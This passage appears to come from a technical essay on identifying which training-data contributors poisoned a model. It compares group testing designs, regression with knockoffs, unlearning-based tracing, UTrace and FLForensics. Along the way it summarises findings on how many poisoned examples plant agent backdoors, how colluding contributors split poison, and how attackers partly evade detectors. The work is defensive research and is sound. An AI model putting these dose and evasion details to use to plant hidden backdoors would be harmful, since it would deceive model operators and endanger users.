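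Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) write in *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* that attacks rely on a "critical mass" of poisoned samples, and that part of a poisoned set is unlikely to reproduce the behaviour. They therefore search for groups of poisoned samples instead of judging each sample separately. For an operator with an assignment matrix, this means that a model may test clean even though an attacker contributed to its training data.

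Some hidden behaviours take many more poisoned examples to plant than others. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent take an unauthorised action. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. Even when 750 poisoned examples made up almost half of the training data, they were sometimes not enough. A contributor with only 86 patients, like the smallest Brazilian hospital, might be unable to plant such a backdoor without accomplices.

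A small dose of poison can also produce a weak backdoor instead of none. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a model of the same size 32 attempts at each triggered prompt. The malicious action appeared at least once on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, and on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents, which is a two-hundredth as much poison. A model with a backdoor that weak would pass almost any test, though these figures come from single training runs.

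In federated learning, the server averages the contributors' updates, so an attacker's share may matter more than it does when the operator pools the data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Xhemrishi and colleagues, one attacker among 15 contributors had little effect, but five had a large effect. According to *XFED* (2026), earlier research found that poisoning a real federated system typically requires control of about 20% of the contributors. That would be two or three of the twelve hospitals.

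Whether attackers would cooperate in this way depends on who the contributors are. *XFED* also gives the counterargument that coordinated attacks on several hospitals or companies are impractical, since each has its own security and monitoring. But researchers have already built federated attacks that spread one backdoor across several contributors, as *Coward* (2025) describes. The problem is harder to dismiss if the contributors are websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that text planted in public comment sections can survive the filters used to prepare training data. One person could therefore poison the data through many sites whose owners are innocent, and tracing the poison to those sites would not identify the attacker.

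### Tests that need more than one bad item

Threshold group testing covers the case where one bad item is not enough. A pool tests positive only if it contains at least γ bad items, so in the earlier notation

yᵢ = 1 exactly when aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≥ γ.

With γ = 1, this is the OR rule. It counts attackers rather than the poisoned examples they supply, so it fits best when all the attackers supply a similar number.

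In the nine-model design, suppose that A and E are the attackers and that a model misbehaves only if it uses data from both. Their lines meet at model 2, so only model 2 misbehaves. COMP then clears A because models 1 and 3 behave normally, and E because models 5 and 8 do. It also clears the other ten hospitals, so it identifies no attackers. The operator can still tell that something is wrong, because model 2 misbehaved even though all four of its hospitals were cleared.

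If the attackers are A and B, whose lines are parallel, no model uses data from both, so all nine behave well and the attack goes undetected. A model trained on everyone's data would still have the backdoor.

Knowing that both attackers are necessary helps only a little. If only model 2 misbehaves, the attackers could be any two of its four hospitals, which leaves six possible pairs. If no model misbehaves, all 12 parallel pairs remain possible.

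A better design for this case swaps the 0s and 1s in the assignment matrix, so that each model uses the eight hospitals it previously left out. A misbehaving model must now include both attackers, so it clears the four hospitals that it leaves out:

| Attackers, both needed | Original models that misbehave | Swapped models that misbehave | Hospitals not cleared by the swapped models |
|---|---|---|---|
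| A and E | 2 | 4, 6, 7, 9 | A, E |
| A and B | none | 7, 8, 9 | A, B |

The swapped design identifies every pair for the same reason that the original design does under the OR rule. An operator who did not know whether one attacker was enough could train both sets of models, 18 in total. Two attackers who need each other corrupt at most one of the original nine models, while one attacker who needs no help corrupts three, so the operator could tell from the outputs which set to use. But the swapped design works only if every attacker is necessary. If there were three attackers and any two were enough, a model might misbehave even though one attacker's data was left out of its training, and that attacker would be wrongly cleared.

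In practice, the threshold is unlikely to be sharp. *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett, 2026) describes an earlier model by Damaschke that allows for this. A test is always negative with up to ℓ bad items and always positive with at least u, but its result is unpredictable in between. The gap is g = u − ℓ − 1. If g is greater than zero, no design can always identify the exact set of attackers, but some designs can limit the errors to g innocent contributors accused and g attackers missed.

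Suppose one attacker is never enough to corrupt a model, two sometimes are, and three always are. Then ℓ = 1, u = 3 and g = 1, so even the best method may accuse one innocent contributor and miss one attacker.

Tran and colleagues study tests whose thresholds the tester can choose. The learning rate might serve as a rough way to set the threshold, because fewer poisoned examples can corrupt a model trained at a higher rate. The paper's theorems assume exact thresholds and error-free tests, which a learning rate would not provide.

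### Misbehaviour without an attacker

The OR rule also requires clean models to behave well, and how often they do depends on what counts as misbehaviour. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, clean models never performed the malicious action, which was a specific command that a clean model would not be expected to produce. But a clean classifier sometimes makes a wrong diagnosis, such as calling a pneumonia image "healthy". Shan and colleagues note that even when all the training data is clean, a suspicious error may come from an inaccurate model or from someone who altered the input after training.

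An honest contributor can also cause a real change in behaviour. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) imagined a company that wants a politically balanced model but accidentally collects too many articles from one side. They simulated this by fine-tuning models on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were slanted. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned a significant political bias. A group test might trace such a bias to one contributor, but it could not show that the contributor meant to cause it.

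Small biases are hard to separate from chance. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over its competitor. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the chosen company in 52.5% of comparisons when trained without poison and in 63.7% when 0.001% of the training text was poisoned.

Suppose an operator asks each model 20 such questions and counts it as corrupted if it favours the chosen company at least 13 times. If the answers are independent, a clean model has about a 19% chance of being counted as corrupted, and a poisoned one has about a 45% chance of passing. Asking more questions would reduce both errors.

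After Graf and colleagues gave the same poisoned model ordinary instruction training, its preference fell to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. An operator should therefore give every model it tests the same later training as the model in service.

### Chance differences between training runs

Models trained on the same data can differ because of the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, changing only the seed. The backdoor worked on 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7% of triggered requests. The four runs had nearly the same training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, so the operator could not have used the loss to recognise the weak backdoor.

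Retraining a model doesn't help detect an attacker who supplied far too little poison, but near the critical dose, each new run has a separate chance of learning the backdoor. Suppose a lone attacker in the nine-model design has an independent 50% chance of corrupting each of its three models. COMP flags the attacker only if all three models show the backdoor, so the attacker escapes seven times out of eight.

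The operator could train three copies of each model with different seeds and treat the model as corrupted if any copy misbehaves. The chance of catching the attacker would rise from 12.5% to about 67%. But if clean copies also misbehave 5% of the time, independently, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 14% per model. More innocent hospitals would then lose the clean results that protect them.

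## Experiments with other ways of locating poisoned data

The closest alternative to a coded design also trains many models on different subsets of the data. It picks the subsets at random, then estimates how much each contributor's data pushes a model towards a suspicious answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed this method in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* and tested it on poisoned images and text. Other researchers trace poisoned data using the finished model and records of its training, without training models on subsets.

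### Average effects over random subsets

A simple way to measure a contributor's influence is to train a model without that contributor's data and see how the output changes. When the model has a backdoor, the output often doesn't change. Lin and colleagues poisoned 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and found that they could remove up to half of the training images at random without weakening the backdoor, since enough poisoned images remained.

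They therefore average the change over random subsets of many sizes. Let U(S) be the score, from 0 to 1, that a model trained on subset S gives to the suspicious label. The average marginal effect of contributor j is

AMEⱼ = E[U(S ∪ {j}) − U(S)],

where E means the average over random subsets S that do not contain j. To draw a subset, the operator picks a probability p at random, for example from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then includes each contributor independently with probability p.

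If hospital A is the only attacker and its backdoor always works, adding A to a subset raises the score from 0 to 1, so A's effect is 1 and every other hospital's is 0. If A and E are both attackers and either can corrupt a model alone, adding A raises the score only when E is absent. This happens half the time on average, so each attacker has an effect of 0.5. If a model misbehaves only when it has data from both, adding A raises the score only when E is present, which also happens half the time, so the effects are again 0.5. COMP would clear both attackers here, but their average marginal effects still identify them.

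### One regression for all contributors

Measuring each effect separately would take many pairs of models per contributor. A regression can use every model to learn about every contributor at once:

1. Draw M random subsets and train a model on each.
2. Record the score that each model gives to the suspicious label.
3. For each model, give a contributor the number 1/p if the subset includes it and −1/(1 − p) if not, where p is the probability used for that subset.
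4. Find the coefficients that best predict the scores from these numbers.

The numbers in step 3 average to zero for every p, which keeps the contributors' columns uncorrelated. As a result, one contributor's coefficient does not absorb another's effect. With unlimited models, each coefficient equals the average marginal effect times a known constant.

Ordinary regression needs at least as many models as contributors. LASSO is a variant for problems where few variables matter. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most of them to exactly zero. If only k of N contributors have any effect, the total error with M models is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(k log N / M). On the order of k log N models are therefore enough, the same growth as for random group testing designs.

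### Decoys that limit false accusations

Some innocent contributors still get small positive coefficients by chance. To see how large these can be, Lin and colleagues use a technique called knockoffs. For each contributor, they add a decoy column to the regression and fill it with separate coin tosses that use the same p. The decoy has no influence on training, so any coefficient it receives is due to chance. A contributor's final score W is its coefficient minus its decoy's, with negative coefficients counted as zero.

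An innocent contributor is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the negative values of W can be used to estimate how many of the positive ones are due to chance. In most experiments, Lin and colleagues used the strictest setting, which accuses only contributors whose W is larger than the size of the most negative W. If W is 0.45 for A, 0.40 for E, 0.05 for K, −0.08 for F and 0 for everyone else, this rule accuses A and E but not K.

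At this setting, their guarantee is at most one false accusation on average, as long as innocent data has no effect on the suspicious answer. One false accusation is minor among 50,000 images but serious among twelve hospitals. The condition also fails for honest contributors with unusual data, such as a clinic with mostly healthy patients.

### How many poisoned sources the regression found

Lin and colleagues use "source" for whatever the regression tests, which can be a contributor or a single image. They set the number of models to c·k log₂ N, where k is the true number of poisoned sources. Precision is the share of flagged sources that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned sources that the method flagged. For each "fine-tuned" model, they started from the finished model and briefly trained it further on the subset.

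| Data | Source | Poisoned | c | Models, about | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last layer only | image | 10 of 4,960 | 8 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | image | 50 of 50,000 | 16 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | image | 50 of 50,000 | 24 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | image | 20 of 49,970 | 8 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
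| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | image | 20 of 49,970 | 48 | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| EMNIST digits, from scratch | writer | 10 of 3,578 | 16 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned | web address | 5 of 5,025 | 12 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, fine-tuned | reviewers | 11 of 1,000 | 24 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Only the last three rows group the data by origin, and even those groups are partly artificial, since all but seven of the 1,000 review sources combine several reviewers at random. These three rows are still encouraging for an operator worried about false accusations, because the method found at least 78% of the poisoned sources and flagged almost no innocent ones.

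The knockoffs account for much of the precision on CIFAR-10. With 50 poisoned images and fine-tuned models, LASSO alone found about 45 of them but also flagged about 14 clean images. Adding knockoffs reduced the false positives to about one and missed only one or two more of the poisoned images.

Fine-tuning was almost 14 times faster than training from scratch in one test, but it starts from a model that already has the backdoor, so the results are noisier. With 20 poisoned images and 2,500 models, recall was 58.8% when training from scratch and 0.8% when fine-tuning.

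Subset size mattered even more. When every subset included each source with probability 0.5, recall fell to 3.2% for the 50 poisoned images with models trained from scratch, and to 7.8% for the ten EMNIST writers. The OR rule would explain the EMNIST result. If any one of ten attackers is enough for the attack to succeed, adding another matters only when the other nine are absent, which happens in about one subset in 500 at p = 0.5 but in about one in seven at p = 0.2. Bshouty's theorem describes this difficulty for an unknown number of attackers, and Lin and colleagues deal with it similarly, by using several subset sizes.

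When contributors form natural groups, the operator can first look for groups that contain attackers and then search within them, using the same models for both steps. In one experiment, 15 of 307,159 reviewers were attackers, and all 15 belonged to two of about 300 groups. With 1,588 models, this approach found 60% of the attackers with almost no false accusations, whereas judging all the reviewers separately found none.

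SCAn, an older outlier detector that needs a sample of clean data, did better than Lin and colleagues' method on two of the datasets grouped by origin. It identified every poisoned source in EMNIST and ImageNet without error, although its own test for a poisoned class did not flag one on ImageNet. It failed on the CIFAR-10 attacks, which used far fewer poisoned images than the EMNIST attack. It also couldn't separate three simultaneous attacks, whereas Lin and colleagues' method usually traced each wrong answer to the right attack, with 96% to 97% precision and 66% to 90% recall.

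### Graded effects or a pattern of yes and no

With perfect tests, the polynomial construction guarantees correct identification with 483 models for the EMNIST case, 209 for ImageNet and 384 for the reviews, far fewer than the roughly 1,900, 740 and 2,600 in the experiments. But each model would use only 1/23, 1/19 or 1/32 of the sources, whereas the random subsets for models trained from scratch used 20% to 80%. Such small subsets may be enough to learn digits, but they are probably too small for ImageNet's thousand classes.

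The regression also uses more of the information in each output. A coded design's decoder uses only whether a model is corrupted or clean, or at most which label it produced. The regression uses the model's score for the suspicious label, so a weak backdoor that raises this score from 0.1 to 0.4 still counts as evidence. The regression also does not assume that one attacker is enough to corrupt a model. Lin and colleagues simulated a task with 1,000 sources in which the output was 1 only when at least two of three particular sources were present, and their method still estimated the effects of those three sources well.

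In exchange, the operator loses a disjunct matrix's worst-case guarantee. The regression's error bound holds only with high probability and contains an unspecified constant. The bound also requires the right LASSO penalty, which the theory does not provide, so Lin and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, a standard trial-and-error method.

If p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value, a game theory measure that divides credit for a joint result fairly. In 2019 Ruoxi Jia and others used ideas from group testing to estimate Shapley values for training data. They test random subsets and use each result to estimate the differences between many contributors' shares at once. Their method assigns credit but does not identify attackers. Lin and colleagues' estimator was more accurate than Jia's method and others when few subsets were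 available, in tests on the simulated task and on 1,000 MNIST images.

### Removing suspects from a finished model

Poison Forensics, the method of Shan and colleagues, starts from a single suspicious answer and searches for the training examples behind it. It needs the finished model and all the training data, but no separately trained models. It works by elimination, like COMP, but on groups of examples:

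1. For each example, estimate how the model would change if it had not learned from that example.
2. Split the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Make the model "unlearn" each cluster in turn, by training it to give every label equal probability on that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest.
4. If the model is still at least as confident in the suspicious answer, clear the cluster.
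5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no more clusters can be cleared.

In one CIFAR-10 attack, the model's loss on the suspicious answer, which is low when the model is confident, started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering photographs, faces and malware, with 1,000 suspicious answers each. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%, and a trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The method raised no false alarms on ordinary mistakes or on inputs altered to fool a clean model. Distinguishing these errors from poisoning is useful because Qiao and colleagues' decoder names contributors on the assumption that an attack has occurred.

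These figures are for training examples, and the method is less accurate at identifying malicious contributors. Jia and colleagues ran it on all the data from a simulated federated network and accused every contributor with an above-average share of flagged examples. On CIFAR-10, they caught all the attackers but also accused 12.5% to 22.5% of the honest contributors, depending on the attack. In one test on photographs of fruit, they accused 37.5% of the honest contributors and missed half of the attackers. The task was difficult mainly because contributors had different mixes of labels, as hospitals do.

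An operator could instead unlearn one contributor's data at a time, as an earlier tool called Camel does. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails when attackers share the same poison. If a model can fit the clean and the poisoned data equally well at once, the best model is the same whatever the proportions of the two, as long as both are present. Removing one of two attackers changes only the proportions. Group testing leads to the same conclusion, because if each model leaves out a single contributor, two attackers who can each plant the backdoor corrupt every model.

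### Matching training data to the wrong answer

Rose and colleagues therefore avoid removal. Their method, UTrace, is for private training, in which several servers compute jointly on encrypted shares of the data so that none of them sees it. During training, the servers save a compressed gradient for every example at several checkpoints. The gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the model's parameters. When a suspicious answer turns up, they compute its gradient too and measure how closely each example's gradient aligns with it:

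score of an example = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × cosine of the angle between the two gradients).

A contributor's responsibility score is the average of its highest example scores, usually the top 32. Averaging over all its data would hide a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones. The score hardly depends on whether another contributor supplied the same poison.

The main experiments divided the data almost evenly among ten contributors, one to four of them attackers. Rose and colleagues used clean models to set a threshold that would accuse about 0.1% of innocent contributors. The table gives the percentage of attackers found on CIFAR-10, by UTrace and then by unlearning one contributor at a time:

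| Attack | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 95 / 100 |
| The same, with noisy labels to mislead unlearning | 99 / 22 | 99 / 6 | 99 / 2 | 95 / 0 |
| False labels on one kind of image | 72 / 92 | 63 / 55 | 47 / 20 | 24 / 2 |
| Correct labels, one target image (Witches' Brew) | 50 / 25 | 19 / 8 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
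| Correct labels, hidden trigger (Sleeper Agent) | 35 / 79 | 26 / 47 | 16 / 23 | 0 / 9 |

UTrace flagged at most 0.1% of innocent contributors in all these cases, while unlearning flagged up to 2.5%. Both methods are weakest against poison with correct labels, especially when it is split among several contributors. In the Witches' Brew attack, UTrace always ranked an attacker first, even when none of the four attackers reached the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but might also have flagged more innocent contributors.

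UTrace takes less computing time than training subset models. Training one CIFAR-10 model privately took about 700 hours, even under the assumption that the servers follow the protocol. Saving the gradients took another 374 hours, after which each trace took under a minute on a fast local network. The nine-model design, plus a model trained on everyone's data, would process four times as much data as the full model alone, which suggests about 2,800 hours in total.

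FLForensics, the federated method of Jia and colleagues, uses a similar comparison. The server stores the joint model and every contributor's update, by default every ten rounds. For a suspicious input x with wrong label y, contributor i's score is

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ)·gₜᵢ,

where t runs over the stored rounds, αₜ is the learning rate, wₜ is the joint model and gₜᵢ is the contributor's update. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction that would make the wrong answer less likely, so a contributor who pushed the other way gets a positive score. To protect honest contributors who hold many examples labelled y, the server computes the second score with a random input in place of x. Those contributors score high on both inputs, but attackers score high mainly on x. The server clusters the contributors by both scores and accuses those whose second score is low relative to their first.

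The experiments covered five datasets and three attacks, mostly with 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious. For every combination of dataset and attack, FLForensics missed at most 12.5% of the attackers and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest contributors. It needed 15 gigabytes of storage for CIFAR-10. Attackers could partly evade it by poisoning each round with a probability of 20%. It then missed 35% of them, but their backdoor worked on only 20% of the inputs with the trigger.

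The risk of flagging innocent contributors is greater when the error has some other cause. In one test, the trigger was so small that the backdoor almost never worked, and FLForensics flagged ten contributors, all innocent. Its rule compares suspicious clusters with their own average, so it flags somebody whenever there is a suspicious cluster. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two scores differ enough to indicate an attack. Unlike FedGT, FLForensics requires the server to see every contributor's update.

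### What a fair comparison would hold equal

None of these four studies compares its method with a coded design, and their results are not directly comparable with those of Qiao and colleagues. Lin and colleagues' 54% recall on CIFAR-10 is for finding individual images among 50,000, while Qiao and colleagues looked for up to three attackers among 16 contributors.

A fair comparison would give every method the same contributors, data, attacks, suspicious inputs and information about the number of attackers. It would include contributors with unusual but honest data, attackers who divide the poison among themselves, and suspicious answers unrelated to poisoning.

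The budget should be measured in total computation and storage, since briefly fine-tuning a model uses far fewer resources than training one from scratch. Each method would also have to leave the operator with an equally accurate model for everyday use. The experimenters could then set the thresholds so that every method flags the same share of innocent contributors, and count how many attackers each method finds.

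Lin and colleagues' method differs from a coded design in both how it chooses subsets and how it decodes the results. Experimenters could separate the effects of these differences by running the regression and a group testing decoder on both random and coded subsets. They should also test each method against attackers who have prepared for it. The noisy labels that misled unlearning might also defeat a coded design, because the corrupted models might no longer output the same wrong label.
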